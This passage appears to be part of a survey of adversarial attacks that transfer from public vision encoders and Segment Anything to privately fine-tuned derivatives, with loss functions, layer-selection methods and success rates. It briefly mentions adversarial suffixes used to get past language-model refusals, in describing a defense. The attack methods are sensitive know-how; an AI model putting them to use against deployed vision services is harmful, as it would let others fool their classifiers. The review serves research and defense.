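Ban and Dong's attacker builds the pattern from the pretraining images, which are not always public. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, gave the attacker only the encoder and some unrelated collection of images. Their method, AdvEncoder, trains a generator that turns one fixed block of random noise into the universal pattern. The generator's loss has three parts:

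$$\mathcal{L}_G=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{hfc}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_q ,$$

with constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ that set their weights. The first part works on the encoder's features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}=\log\frac{\exp\big(S(g(x_i^{adv}),g(x_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\big(S(g(x_i^{adv}),g(x_j))/\tau\big)} .$$

Here $g$ is the encoder, $x_i$ an image, $x_i^{adv}$ the same image with the pattern added, $S$ the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, and $\tau$ a constant that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The numerator is large when the altered image still resembles its original, and the denominator is large when it resembles other images. Lowering the loss drives apart two versions of the same image, which is the opposite of what contrastive pretraining does.

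Without labels, the attacker can't tell whether this has moved the features out of their class. Zhou and colleagues added the second part for this reason:

$$\mathcal{L}_{hfc}=-\lVert H(x^{adv})-H(x)\rVert_2 .$$

The filter $H$ keeps only an image's high-frequency content, such as fine texture and sharp edges. Image classifiers rely heavily on texture, so a pattern that changes texture is more likely to cause a misclassification. The third part, $\mathcal{L}_q=\lVert x^{adv}-x\rVert_2$, keeps the change small, and the attacker also clips the pattern to the budget. The generator can produce either a faint perturbation over the whole image, with a budget of 10/255, or a visible patch that covers 3 percent of the image.

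The researchers tested small encoders (ResNet-18) from fourteen pretraining methods, with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet versions for each method, against four tasks: CIFAR-10, STL10, traffic signs and 100 ImageNet classes. The attacker's images came from either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In the main experiments the owner kept the encoder frozen and trained only a linear layer on top. The perturbation succeeded 78.7 percent of the time on average for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and 73.6 percent for those pretrained on ImageNet. The patch reached 87.8 and 93.4 percent, respectively.

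These rates aren't comparable with Ban and Dong's. Zhou and colleagues don't state their rule for success, but it must count changed answers rather than errors, because they report a rate of 6.76 percent for one rival attack on a derivative that was already wrong on 37.5 percent of images. Some of the derivatives were also inaccurate before any attack. On the 100 ImageNet classes, those built on ImageNet encoders were right only 38 to 57 percent of the time, and answers that uncertain are easy to change. Traffic signs are a better test because the derivatives of ImageNet encoders classified 88 to 96 percent of them correctly. The perturbation still succeeded on 64 to 86 percent of those images.

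The patch results also suggest that the attack works by making the classifier give every patched image the same answer. That would change about 90 percent of answers in a balanced ten-class task and 99 percent in a hundred-class task, and with ImageNet encoders the patch's rates were mostly close to those figures. A plot of the features also shows the altered images clustered together, far from all the normal ones. An owner would quickly notice a classifier giving one answer to everything, unless the attacker used the pattern sparingly.

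Zhou and colleagues conclude that encoders pretrained with SimCLR and MoCo resist the attack better than others, and they name SupCon among the weaker methods. The results for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 fit this conclusion, with an average attack success rate of 61.0 percent for one version of MoCo and 88.4 percent for SupCon. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, however, SupCon had the lowest rate of all fourteen methods, at 66.9 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the same version of MoCo. The attack was stronger when the attacker's images resembled the pretraining or task images.

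In a comparison on STL10 with six encoders pretrained on ImageNet, AdvEncoder's perturbation succeeded 56.3 percent of the time on average, against 45.8 percent for the original universal attack and 42.3 percent for the best version of Ban and Dong's attack. The conditions favored AdvEncoder. The attacker had CIFAR-10 images instead of the pretraining set, and the owner left the encoder frozen, so Ban and Dong's attack gained no advantage from targeting the layers that change least in fine-tuning.

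Zhou and colleagues tested full fine-tuning mainly on a single encoder, pretrained with MoCo, and report that the attack remained strong. They also successfully attacked object detection and segmentation models fine-tuned from a larger MoCo encoder. Ban and Dong's tests on ten tasks provide much broader evidence of how the attack works when owners retrain the whole network.

### Choosing the wrong answer

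The secret head divides the feature space into classes. An attacker who wants any wrong answer can move an image's features in almost any direction, because a large enough move will cross some class boundary. To get a specific wrong answer without knowing the boundaries, the attacker needs features known to belong to the target class and must move the image's features close to them.

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* takes that position from a *threat image*, any picture the attacker selects. A generator $G$ learns to produce a separate perturbation for each image $x$ by minimising

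$$\alpha\,\lVert E(x+G(x))-E(x_t)\rVert_2+\lVert G(x)\rVert_2 ,$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $x_t$ the threat image and $\alpha$ a weight. The first term pulls the features of the altered image towards those of the threat image, and the second keeps the change small. This is the feature matching of 2018, except that the generator, once trained, needs no further optimisation for a new image.

Each image needs its own perturbation because each starts from a different point in the encoder's feature space. A single pattern optimised for all images forced the chosen answer 34.9 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, 76.1 percent on STL10 and 9.1 percent on ANIMALS10, a collection of animal photographs. With the generator, the rate was above 99.9 percent on all three. The shared pattern did well on STL10 probably because universal patterns tend to push all images to one answer, though the attacker has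 little control over which one.

The main tests used ResNet-18 encoders from ten pretraining methods, all pretrained on CIFAR-10 and kept frozen. Average success ranged from 60.8 to 100 percent over nine combinations of attacker's images and task. The lowest average occurred when the attacker had only CIFAR-10 images and the target was an ANIMALS10 derivative. In that case, success against individual encoders ranged from 21.2 to 98.3 percent, so some derivatives trained on unfamiliar data still resisted the attack. The paper doesn't state its perturbation budget as a number, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the other attacks.

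The attacker also has less control than the word "targeted" suggests, because they choose a picture and not a label. Some threat images showed a butterfly, an elephant or a spider, none of which is a CIFAR-10 class. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the derivative gave the altered image the same label as the threat image, and on CIFAR-10 those three pictures succeeded 85 to 98 percent of the time. An attacker who wants a particular label has to guess that the task includes it and find a picture to which the derivative would give that label.

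In a further test, the owner fine-tuned the encoder on STL10. Five of the six encoders tested still gave the chosen answer at least 97.7 percent of the time, and the sixth averaged 84.3 percent. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning barely changed the encoder's weights. That is likely here, since nine of STL10's ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10, the pretraining data. But the test left out W-MSE and MoCo v3, the two pretraining methods on which the attack had done worst with a frozen encoder on the same task. It is therefore weak evidence about owners who retrain heavily for an unfamiliar task, whose fine-tuned models should be harder to control.

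### Does the attacker need the right encoder?

The same paper built attacks on one encoder and tested them on others that shared its architecture and pretraining images but not its pretraining method. On average, the attacks produced the attacker's chosen answer 56 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the encoder they were built on, though rates for individual pairs of encoders ranged from 3.6 to 99.9 percent. Similar encoders therefore share much of the weakness, and an attacker who guesses the wrong base may still succeed, though less reliably.

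The result is similar for medical images. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) optimised one universal perturbation on UNI2-h, a public encoder for microscope images of tissue. The perturbation lowered the accuracy of linear classifiers built on the frozen UNI2-h encoder, and of those built on six other encoders that were not used to optimise it.

Other 2025 papers extend the approach to more tasks and to video. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, disrupt an encoder's features as much as possible, then measure the damage on several tasks at once and how well the attack transfers between encoders. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) designs a task-agnostic attack for encoders that use attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate parts of an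 image to each other. For video, *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) considers an attacker who could in principle fine-tune a copy of the public model to imitate the private one, but would find this difficult without the owner's data. It therefore attacks the public model directly and uses the resulting perturbations against fine-tuned versions.

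## Image classifiers fine-tuned in different ways: how the size and kind of change matters

Retraining every layer protected the 2018 flower classifier almost completely but the insect classifier hardly at all. Ban and Dong's first-layer patterns worked on most of the fully fine-tuned networks they tested. Knowing that the owner fine-tuned the whole network is therefore not enough to predict whether an attack will carry over. Researchers have compared models fine-tuned in different ways to find out which property of the delta matters.

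### Networks that share an ancestor and networks that don't

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, tested whether attacks built on a base network work better against its fine-tuned version than against an unrelated network. In one of their five settings, they trained a network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and fine-tuned a copy on 74 images from USPS, another set of handwritten digits. For comparison, they trained a second USPS network from random weights. They altered USPS test images with the one-step gradient method, using only the MNIST network. Both sets have the same ten labels, so the attack could use the MNIST network's head.

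The largest perturbation allowed was 0.125 on pixel values that run from −1 to 1, or about 16/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. At that size, the independent network still classified more than 80 percent of the altered images correctly, while the fine-tuned one classified only 17.53 percent correctly. The attacker used the same kind of surrogate in both cases, so the difference comes from the inherited weights.

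Another experiment used a less direct link, in which the attacker's MNIST network and the owner's USPS network were both fine-tuned from a network trained on photographed house numbers. An attacker who fine-tunes a public base on their own data would be in this position. Accuracy under attack was 70.59 percent, so sharing a common ancestor helped the attacker much less than having the direct parent of the owner's network.

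These tests favoured the attacker, since the task stayed the same and the owner had only 74 images.

Zhang and colleagues also measured transfer with

$$\gamma = \frac{a_b - a_w}{a_w},$$

where $a_b$ is the derivative's accuracy on images built with the surrogate and $a_w$ its accuracy on images built with the derivative itself. A value near zero means that the attacker loses almost nothing by not having the derivative. Fine-tuned networks usually had lower values than independent ones, and for the network fine-tuned on USPS the value fell below zero, so the base was a better tool for attacking the derivative than the derivative itself.

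That result is mostly a sign of a weak direct attack. Someone with full access to the derivative can also run the attack on the public base, so the best attack with full access can't be worse than the best attack without it. The study used only the one-step method, which fine-tuning made less effective. In the setting from house numbers to MNIST, the fine-tuned network was 84.96 percent accurate under the direct attack, compared with 50.86 percent for the one trained from scratch. The measure $\gamma$ also falls when $a_w$, the accuracy under the direct attack, rises, even if the transferred attack does the same damage. If two networks are each 60 percent accurate under the transferred attack, but one is 40 percent accurate under the direct attack and the other 60, their values of $\gamma$ are 0.5 and 0, so the plain accuracies are easier to interpret.

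In one setting, a common ancestor didn't help the attacker. Two networks were fine-tuned from the same MNIST model, one on photographed house numbers and the other on synthetic digits with coloured backgrounds, and $\gamma$ was higher than for independent networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that handwritten digits are too unlike the two later datasets. In a related test, they took networks trained on USPS and on house numbers and fine-tuned them for MNIST. The attack transferred better from the USPS network, whose training data looks more like MNIST. This fits the idea that a smaller change to the base leaves more of its weaknesses in place. But a network trained on USPS would probably also be a better surrogate for an MNIST classifier that shared no weights with it, so the test doesn't isolate the size of the change.

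### Choosing which layers to attack

Later work moved from small digit classifiers to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a *token*, a vector that each layer updates. In ViT-base, the middle-sized version, every layer outputs 197 tokens of 768 numbers each.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, needed a way to judge an attack without seeing the derivative. They compare the tokens of the original image $x$ with those of the altered image $x'$ at layer $k$ of the base model:

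$$\mathrm{ATCS}^{k}(x,x') = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\big(f^{k}(x)_t,\; f^{k}(x')_t\big).$$

Here $f^k(x)_t$ is token $t$ at that layer and $T$ is the set of tokens. The value is 1 if the attack has changed nothing and falls as the tokens turn away from their original directions. On three base models and their fully fine-tuned CIFAR-10 versions, attacks that lowered this value further on the base succeeded more often on the derivative, whichever layer they targeted. An attacker can therefore use the base model to decide which layer to attack.

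The method first attacks only the first layer. If the similarity there falls below a fixed threshold, the attack stops. Otherwise, it simultaneously attacks every layer from a third of the way up through the top, finds the four whose tokens changed direction the most, and starts again with only those four. This takes less computation than attacking each layer separately and gives nearly the same ranking.

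The best layers to attack depended on the base model's pretraining. Zheng and colleagues used three ViT-base models pretrained on ImageNet. The most vulnerable layers were the first three in MAE, a masked autoencoder; layers 7 to 9 in DINO, which was trained with a contrastive method; and the last two in AugReg, which was trained on labels. The MAE result helps to explain why Ban and Dong's first-layer attack did so well on their transformer, another masked autoencoder. When Zheng and colleagues ran that attack against fully fine-tuned derivatives, the average error rate was 94.7 percent for MAE but only 34.4 percent for AugReg and 23.0 percent for DINO.

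### Full fine-tuning against small adapters

Zheng and colleagues then varied the delta by fine-tuning each base model in three ways for the ten tasks Ban and Dong had used. They retrained all the weights, trained LoRA matrices, or trained AdaptFormer modules, which are small networks that run alongside a transformer's fully connected layers. LoRA and AdaptFormer both leave the base weights unchanged. The attacker had the test images but not the fine-tuned model, and could change each colour value by up to 10/255.

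Like Ban and Dong, they report error rates as success rates, so the table includes the error rate without an attack, calculated from their reported accuracies. All figures are averages over the ten tasks and three base models.

| Attack | All weights retrained | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| Ban and Dong's universal pattern | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |
| Older attack on one fixed layer, separate for each image | 82.5% | 85.8% | 92.5% |
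| Downstream Transfer Attack | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that adapters leave a derivative more exposed than full fine-tuning does, but the evidence from their own attack is weak. The difference of about two points between LoRA and full fine-tuning comes almost entirely from DINO on two tasks. The error rate was 37.1 percent after full fine-tuning and 78.0 percent with LoRA on house numbers, and 74.8 and 90.3 percent on CIFAR-10. Over DINO's other eight tasks, the average was 96.2 percent after full fine-tuning and 96.9 percent with LoRA. AugReg was slightly more vulnerable after full fine-tuning.

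Such a strong attack reveals little difference between the schemes, because most derivatives fail on nearly every image. The weaker attacks show larger differences in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues also attacked derivatives of a base model that its developer had pretrained on adversarial examples, which lowered success rates to below 30 percent for full fine-tuning and below 45 percent for LoRA. The LoRA versions did almost 10 points worse under attack, although the two had similar accuracy without one.

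To explain the difference, Zheng and colleagues compared each derivative's features with the base model's. The adapter versions' features were closer to the base model's than those of the fully fine-tuned versions. In every derivative, features were closer to the base model's for altered images than for unaltered ones, so fine-tuning had changed the response to ordinary images more than the response to attacks.

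Zheng and colleagues tuned the settings of every attack and reported the best result, so their success rates, like those in Ban and Dong's study, are probably higher than a real attacker would get.

### When full fine-tuning stopped the attack

Pulfer and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found a far larger gap. They trained a classifier for ImageNet's thousand categories on each of three public encoders, and either froze the encoder, added rank-8 LoRA matrices, or retrained everything. The attack changed each image to turn the frozen encoder's features as far as possible from their original direction, without using any head. The table gives accuracy under attack on ten easy ImageNet classes.

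| Public encoder | Frozen, new head only | LoRA | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA gave almost no protection, as in Zheng and colleagues' study, but full fine-tuning nearly stopped the attack. Training a head on the frozen encoder and attacking through it worked somewhat better against two of the fully fine-tuned models, MAE (77.1 percent accuracy) and MSN (75.7 percent), but not against DINOv2.

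Pulfer and colleagues used smaller perturbations than Zheng and colleagues. They limited overall distortion to the equivalent of a typical change of about 2.5 steps per colour value, with a maximum of 8. They also attacked the encoder's last layer, which was among the most effective choices against a frozen encoder. But Ban and Dong found that fine-tuning tends to change the later layers more than the earlier ones.

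The attack method may matter as much as the size of the change allowed. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked classifiers built on one encoder with images crafted on a separately pretrained one, allowing changes about two and a half times as large. A classifier built on MSN kept 75.1 percent accuracy against the basic method. A more advanced method designed for transfer cut that to 17.9 percent at the same distortion. Since better optimisation helped this much between encoders that share no weights, it would probably also reduce the 84 to 92 percent accuracy of the fully fine-tuned models.

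Arakelyan and colleagues used almost the same method, and their attack on the public encoder's features stayed effective after full fine-tuning. It is hard to tell why the results differ, because their success rates include ordinary errors and they took their attack settings from earlier transfer studies without stating the budget. For attacks built on a surrogate classifier, they also ranked the importance of the owner's choices that an attacker might not know. Whether the owner had retrained the whole network mattered most, followed by the owner's dataset, and then whether the new head had one layer or three.

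They also made pairs of classifiers from one public encoder with the same data and training recipe, changing only the batch size (the number of images in each training step). They used one classifier in each pair as the surrogate for the other. On average, it was no better a surrogate than the public encoder alone. At least for that encoder, an attacker who had its weights would have gained little by learning how the owner fine-tuned them.

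### The training recipe behind the label

Whether a model was fine-tuned with LoRA or in full reveals little about how far training moved its weights. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) points out that earlier work rarely separates the effect of the fine-tuning method from that of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. It compares LoRA with another method at the same four learning rates, from one millionth to fifty millionths, over 80 training runs. The study measures changes in the model's attention and how well it keeps its abilities on other data. It doesn't test attacks, but its warning applies to attack studies too. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Pulfer and colleagues report how attack transfer changes with the learning rate or the rank of the LoRA matrices, so part of the gap between their full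 and LoRA versions could come from different training settings.

The kind of adapter matters to an attacker who trains a surrogate. *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification*, a 2024 comparison of fine-tuning methods on one vision transformer, found that attacks transferred better between adapters of the same type than between different types. For example, attack images built on a model with small modules inserted into the network reduced accuracy to 40.71 percent on a model with a similar design and to 49.14 percent on a LoRA model. All these models had the same base weights, so the difference comes from the adapters.

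### Why the direction of the change matters

A short calculation shows how two deltas of the same size can have opposite effects on an attack. Let $s_b(x)$ be the score that the base model gives the correct answer for input $x$, and $s_t(x)$ the derivative's score for the same answer. Write $d(x)$ for the difference between their gradients, $\nabla s_t(x) - \nabla s_b(x)$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the change in the derivative's score is approximately

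$$s_t(x+\delta) - s_t(x) \;\approx\; \langle \nabla s_b(x), \delta\rangle + \langle d(x), \delta\rangle .$$

The term with $\nabla s_b$ is the perturbation's effect on the base model. The term with $d$ is the delta's contribution, which depends only on how the delta changes the model's sensitivity in the direction of the perturbation. If the two models have different tasks, the same formula holds for any feature that both compute.

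In a simple example, a base model's score is a weighted sum of two inputs, with weights $(1, 1)$. The attacker can change each input by up to 0.1 and lowers both by that amount, which reduces the base score by 0.2. The example also includes three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Delta | Derivative's weights | Drop from the base model's attack | Drop from the best direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
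| $(2, 0)$ | $(3, 1)$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $(0, -2)$ | $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| $(2, -2)$ | $(3, -1)$ | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The deltas $(2, 0)$ and $(0, -2)$ are the same size. With $(2, 0)$, the attack built on the base does twice as much damage to the derivative as to the base, and an attacker who had the derivative could do no better. With $(0, -2)$, the same attack does nothing, because lowering the second input now raises the score by as much as lowering the first reduces it. This derivative is still vulnerable to an attacker who knows its weights. Lowering the first input and raising the second would reduce its score by 0.2, the same drop as in the base model. The third delta is larger than either of the others, but the attack built on the base does as much damage to the derivative as to the base.

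The size of the delta alone doesn't determine whether an attack transfers, because the effect of a drop in score also depends on the starting score. An input that scores 0.3 with weights $(3, 1)$ falls to −0.1 and is misclassified, while one that scores 0.5 is still classified correctly.

For the one-step attack with a per-pixel budget, the general rule is

$$\frac{\text{effect on the derivative}}{\text{effect on the base}} \;\approx\; 1 + \frac{\langle d,\, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla s_b)\rangle}{\lVert \nabla s_b\rVert_1},$$

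where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. A delta has to oppose the base model's gradient consistently, over many pixels, to bring this ratio near zero. Suppose that at each of an image's 150,000 colour values the delta changes the gradient by as much as the gradient itself, but with a random sign. The changes mostly cancel out, and the last term is typically only about 0.3 percent. A large change that has nothing to do with the attack therefore leaves its effect almost intact.

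A multi-step attack, however, also relies on how the base model's gradient changes as the image is modified, and fine-tuning can alter that without changing the gradient at the original image. This may be one reason full fine-tuning had so much effect in Pulfer and colleagues' test.

The same reasoning suggests why LoRA usually gives little protection. If a perturbation shifts the input to a layer by $e$, the layer's output shifts by $W_0 e + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAe$. The matrix $A$ has only $r$ rows, so the LoRA term responds only to the part of $e$ that lies in at most $r$ directions. At rank 8 in a layer with 768 inputs, a shift in a random direction has about 1 percent of its squared length in those directions. Most of the perturbation therefore passes through the public weights alone, unless training has made the adapter sensitive to it.

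An owner can also train an adapter specifically to disrupt attacks. *Snare* (2026) uses a LoRA adapter to protect language models by disrupting the search for adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker appends to a request to get past a model's refusals. In three model families, suffixes built on the base model worked well on that model but almost never on the adapted version.

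## Segment Anything and its specialised versions: where the base model's gradient misleads

A *segmentation* model decides which pixels of a picture belong to an object, whereas a classifier gives one answer for the whole picture. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a public, general-purpose segmentation model. A user clicks on a spot or draws a box, and SAM returns a *mask*, the set of pixels that make up the object there. It has a large encoder for the picture, a small one for the click or box, and a small *mask decoder* that combines their features into a mask. SAM comes in three sizes, named after their picture encoders: ViT-B with 91 million weights, ViT-L with 308 million and ViT-H with 636 million.

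SAM was trained on SA-1B, a very large collection of ordinary images, and it can fail badly on other material. In *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?* (2023), Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured a balanced error rate of 40.51 percent when SAM had to find shadows. This rate averages the error rates on shadowed and unshadowed pixels, so guessing gives 50 percent. They froze SAM's largest encoder, added small trained modules that feed task information into each of its layers, and fine-tuned SAM's mask decoder, which reduced the error rate to 1.43 percent. The same method produced a model that finds camouflaged animals.

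Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Customized Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted Segment Anything to outline organs in CT scans. They used the smallest encoder, kept its weights fixed, added LoRA matrices of rank 4 and retrained the decoder. The parts they changed make up 5.25 percent of the model's size.

### How fine-tuning turns the gradient

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, attacked all three of these specialised models using only the public SAM. Their attacker has the image to be altered but has no access to the fine-tuned model or its training data, and does not know its task. Because the owner has retrained the decoder, the attacker targets the encoder, changing the image to move its features as far as possible from their original values.

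The difficulty is that the attacker can only measure this distance in SAM. Earlier, a first-order calculation showed how a delta can strengthen or cancel the effect of a perturbation built on the base. Xia and colleagues follow the same mismatch through the layers of the encoder. They divide the encoder into $m$ blocks. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of SAM's $i$-th block, which describes how its output responds to small changes in its input, and let $H_i$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to that matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient for the derivative, $g_t$, differs from the gradient the attacker computes on SAM, $g_b$, by

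$$g_t-g_b=\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}(J_i+H_i)-\prod_{i=1}^{m}J_i\Big).$$

With two blocks, the bracket is $H_2J_1+J_2H_1+H_2H_1$. Each term carries a change in one block through the rest of the encoder, so small changes can build up with depth.

Suppose a pixel affects some feature along two routes through ten layers. In SAM one route contributes $+1.0$ and the other $-0.8$, for a total gradient of $+0.2$, so the attacker brightens the pixel to raise the feature. Suppose fine-tuning then makes every layer on the negative route 3 percent more responsive. That route now contributes $-0.8\times1.03^{10}$, or about $-1.08$, and the total is $-0.08$, so the attacker should have darkened the pixel. If fine-tuning had made every layer on both routes 3 percent more responsive, the gradient would have grown but kept its sign, and the attack would have been unaffected because each step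 uses only the sign.

Xia and colleagues conclude that an attacker who simply maximises the feature distance in SAM will follow a gradient that deviates far from the fine-tuned model's. Their formula is an identity, since $H_i$ is defined as whatever fine-tuning changed, and it doesn't bound the deviation. It also evaluates both gradients at the fine-tuned model's intermediate outputs, which the attacker doesn't have. If the owner left the encoder frozen, every $H_i$ is zero and there is no deviation. Otherwise, the deviation's effect on the attack depends on how the changes combine across layers for the given image.

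The size therefore has to be measured. Xia and colleagues altered images using a standard gradient attack with momentum, where each step also follows the direction of earlier steps, and compared how far the features moved in SAM and in each derivative. On CT scans and shadows, the features moved a long way in SAM but much less in the derivative. On camouflaged animals, they moved almost as far in the derivative as in SAM.

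Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because pictures of camouflaged animals resemble SAM's training images and CT scans don't. Training may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues trained the shadow model for 90 passes over its data and the camouflage model for 20, and plain SAM was already fairly good at camouflage, so the shadow model's delta probably had more to change. Both models have the same encoder and kind of adapter, so the type of fine-tuning alone would not have predicted the difference.

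### A learned starting point and imitated fine-tuning

Xia and colleagues add two things to the momentum attack. The first is a better starting point. Before attacking any image, they learn a single universal pattern on SAM's largest encoder from 20,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from SA-1B. The pattern has two goals: it must disturb the features of most images by itself, and a few more gradient steps from it on a particular image must do a lot of damage. The method repeatedly computes an improved pattern for each goal and moves the shared pattern towards their average.

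The reasoning is that a weakness common to thousands of images belongs to the base model and should survive fine-tuning. This survival is an assumption, because the pattern is learned without any fine-tuned model. When the attack begins, one extra step adjusts the pattern to bring the new image's average features closer to those of natural images.

The other addition deals with the deviation itself. The attacker can't know $H_i$, so Xia and colleagues replace it with random noise multiplied by SAM's own $J_i$. After they drop the terms in which several noises multiply each other, the attacker has to maximise

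$$\mathcal{L}_{GR}=\Big\lVert \Delta_m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\,\Delta_i\Big\rVert ,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference that the perturbation makes to the output of block $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise. The usual attack maximises only the final difference $\Delta_m$. Adding random amounts of the earlier differences discourages a perturbation that works only if the later blocks process features exactly as they do in SAM. The noise stands for the attacker's ignorance and is not a realistic model of fine-tuning. Zhang and Liu's LoRA matrices, for example, can respond to only four directions in each layer they modify, while the noise has no such structure.

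### Results on scans, shadows and camouflage

Every attack took ten gradient steps and could change each colour value by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. For CT scans, the table gives the Dice score as a percentage. This is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. For camouflage on the COD10K dataset, it gives the S-measure, which rates from 0 to 1 how well the structure of the predicted mask matches that of the true one. A successful attack lowers these two scores and raises the shadow error rate.

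| Attack built on SAM | CT scans (Dice) | Shadows (error rate) | Camouflage (S-measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 |
| Momentum attack | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| Best of four other transfer attacks, for each task | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.366 |
| Momentum with learned starting point | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.361 |
| Momentum with noise correction | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.369 |
| Momentum with both | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |

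On CT scans, the noise correction produced nearly all of the improvement. The starting point may have helped little because Xia and colleagues learned it on the largest encoder, while the medical model uses the smallest. On shadows, the correction and the starting point together improved the attack by more than the sum of their separate gains. On camouflage, the plain momentum attack had already ruined the masks, leaving little to improve. This pattern fits the claim that the correction helps most where fine-tuning has changed the gradient most. On CT scans and shadows, the gaps between the methods were far larger than the variation across five repeated runs on a subset of the data.

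Under attack, the specialised model's shadow error rate was 12.46 percent, almost nine times its normal rate but still far better than the 40.51 percent that plain SAM got on the same dataset. When Xia and colleagues combined their additions with another transfer attack, PGN, the shadow error rate rose to 33.98 percent. On CT scans, the same combination was weaker than their standard version, with a Dice score of 9.62. An attacker without access to the derivative could not tell which version to use.

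Xia and colleagues report no results for random noise of the same size or for a direct attack on the derivatives, so it is hard to say how fragile these models are in general. They also didn't build attacks on an encoder unrelated to SAM. Their closest test used attacks built on one size of SAM against the other sizes. With both additions, attacks built on the smallest model cut the largest model's average precision (a score for how well the predicted masks match the true ones) to 8.43, compared with 24.20 for the momentum attack. But when the attacks were built on ViT-L, the additions made them slightly worse against both other sizes, so a correction meant for fine-tuned copies doesn't reliably help against a related model that was trained separately.

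All three derivatives tested also kept SAM's encoder weights fixed and added small modules, so the results don't cover models whose owners retrain the whole encoder.

### Hiding an object from a live service

In *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, Shen, Li and Wang (2024) aim instead to make SAM fail wherever the user clicks inside a rectangle that the attacker picks in a picture. The earlier Attack-SAM required the attacker to know the exact point of the click. Shen and colleagues lay a grid of points over the rectangle and change the picture to shrink the masks that SAM returns for all of them. Unlike Xia and colleagues' attack, theirs works through the mask decoder.

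They measured the overlap between the masks before and after the attack, as a share of the two masks' combined area. On the smallest SAM, with a budget of 8/255 and full access, the overlap was 1.52 percent. When they gave the same attacked pictures to the largest SAM, it was 40.75 percent. They then randomly changed the picture's frequency content, its mixture of fine texture and smooth areas, while computing each gradient. This is meant to imitate models that rely on different parts of that mixture, much as Xia and colleagues' noise is meant to imitate unknown fine-tuning. With these changes, the overlap on the largest SAM fell to 9.34 percent.

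The improved attack, still built on the smallest SAM, had very uneven effects on eight other SAM-type models. It left an overlap of 2.61 percent for the smallest version of HQ-SAM, a refinement of SAM that produces finer masks, and 29.50 percent for the largest. The overlap was 57.01 percent for MobileSAM, a lightweight model, and 55.38 percent for the larger version of Fast-SAM. The two EfficientSAM models had low overlap, at 7.75 and 11.62 percent, but these figures hardly changed when the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 16/255. That suggests something other than the perturbation kept them low, such as a poor match between the models' masks and the reference masks.

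Shen and colleagues then uploaded a few hand-picked pictures to Meta's public SAM demonstration site and inspected the results by eye. The attack succeeded on some images but was less effective than in the laboratory, and clicks at some points in the rectangle still produced a proper mask. The web interface did not allow large-scale testing, so there is no success rate to compare with the laboratory figures.

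Shen and colleagues guess that the site resisted the attack because it used countermeasures or processed the images before segmenting them. Processing is plausible because resizing or recompressing a picture can remove much of a change of a few brightness steps, but they did not test this by processing their own images. The site may also have run a different model from the one they used. Their laboratory figure of 9.34 percent is an average over many images and clicks, so some clicks would probably have survived the attack even on the largest SAM with no countermeasure. A handful of images is too few to tell these explanations apart.

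The site offered SAM itself, without private fine-tuning, so the secret weight changes that owners of specialised models rely on did not weaken the attack. An attacker who knows the base model still has to get the perturbation through the rest of the service intact, a step that laboratory attacks skip.

### Later attacks and later versions of SAM

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated and improved on Xia and colleagues' attack in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*. They look for a region of altered pictures that all disturb SAM's features, rather than a single picture, and pick one from it at random. Their attack raised the shadow model's error rate from 1.01 to 13.23 percent, compared with 11.96 percent for the older attack at the same budget.

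They also found a way to start that needs far fewer images. Drawing a picture's features towards the average of 40 SA-1B images gave an error rate of 11.52 percent, compared with 10.76 percent for the pattern learned from 20,000 images in the same setup. The learned pattern may therefore have captured less of a lasting weakness in SAM than the effort of learning it suggests. Much of the benefit may come from moving unusual pictures closer to the kind on which SAM's gradients are informative.

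They also tested Attack-SAM, which works through SAM's public decoder. On the CAMO collection of camouflaged animals, it reduced the S-measure only from 0.847 to 0.658, while the momentum attack on the encoder reduced it to 0.372. This supports the choice to attack the encoder, even though Chen and colleagues had initialised their decoder with SAM's weights.

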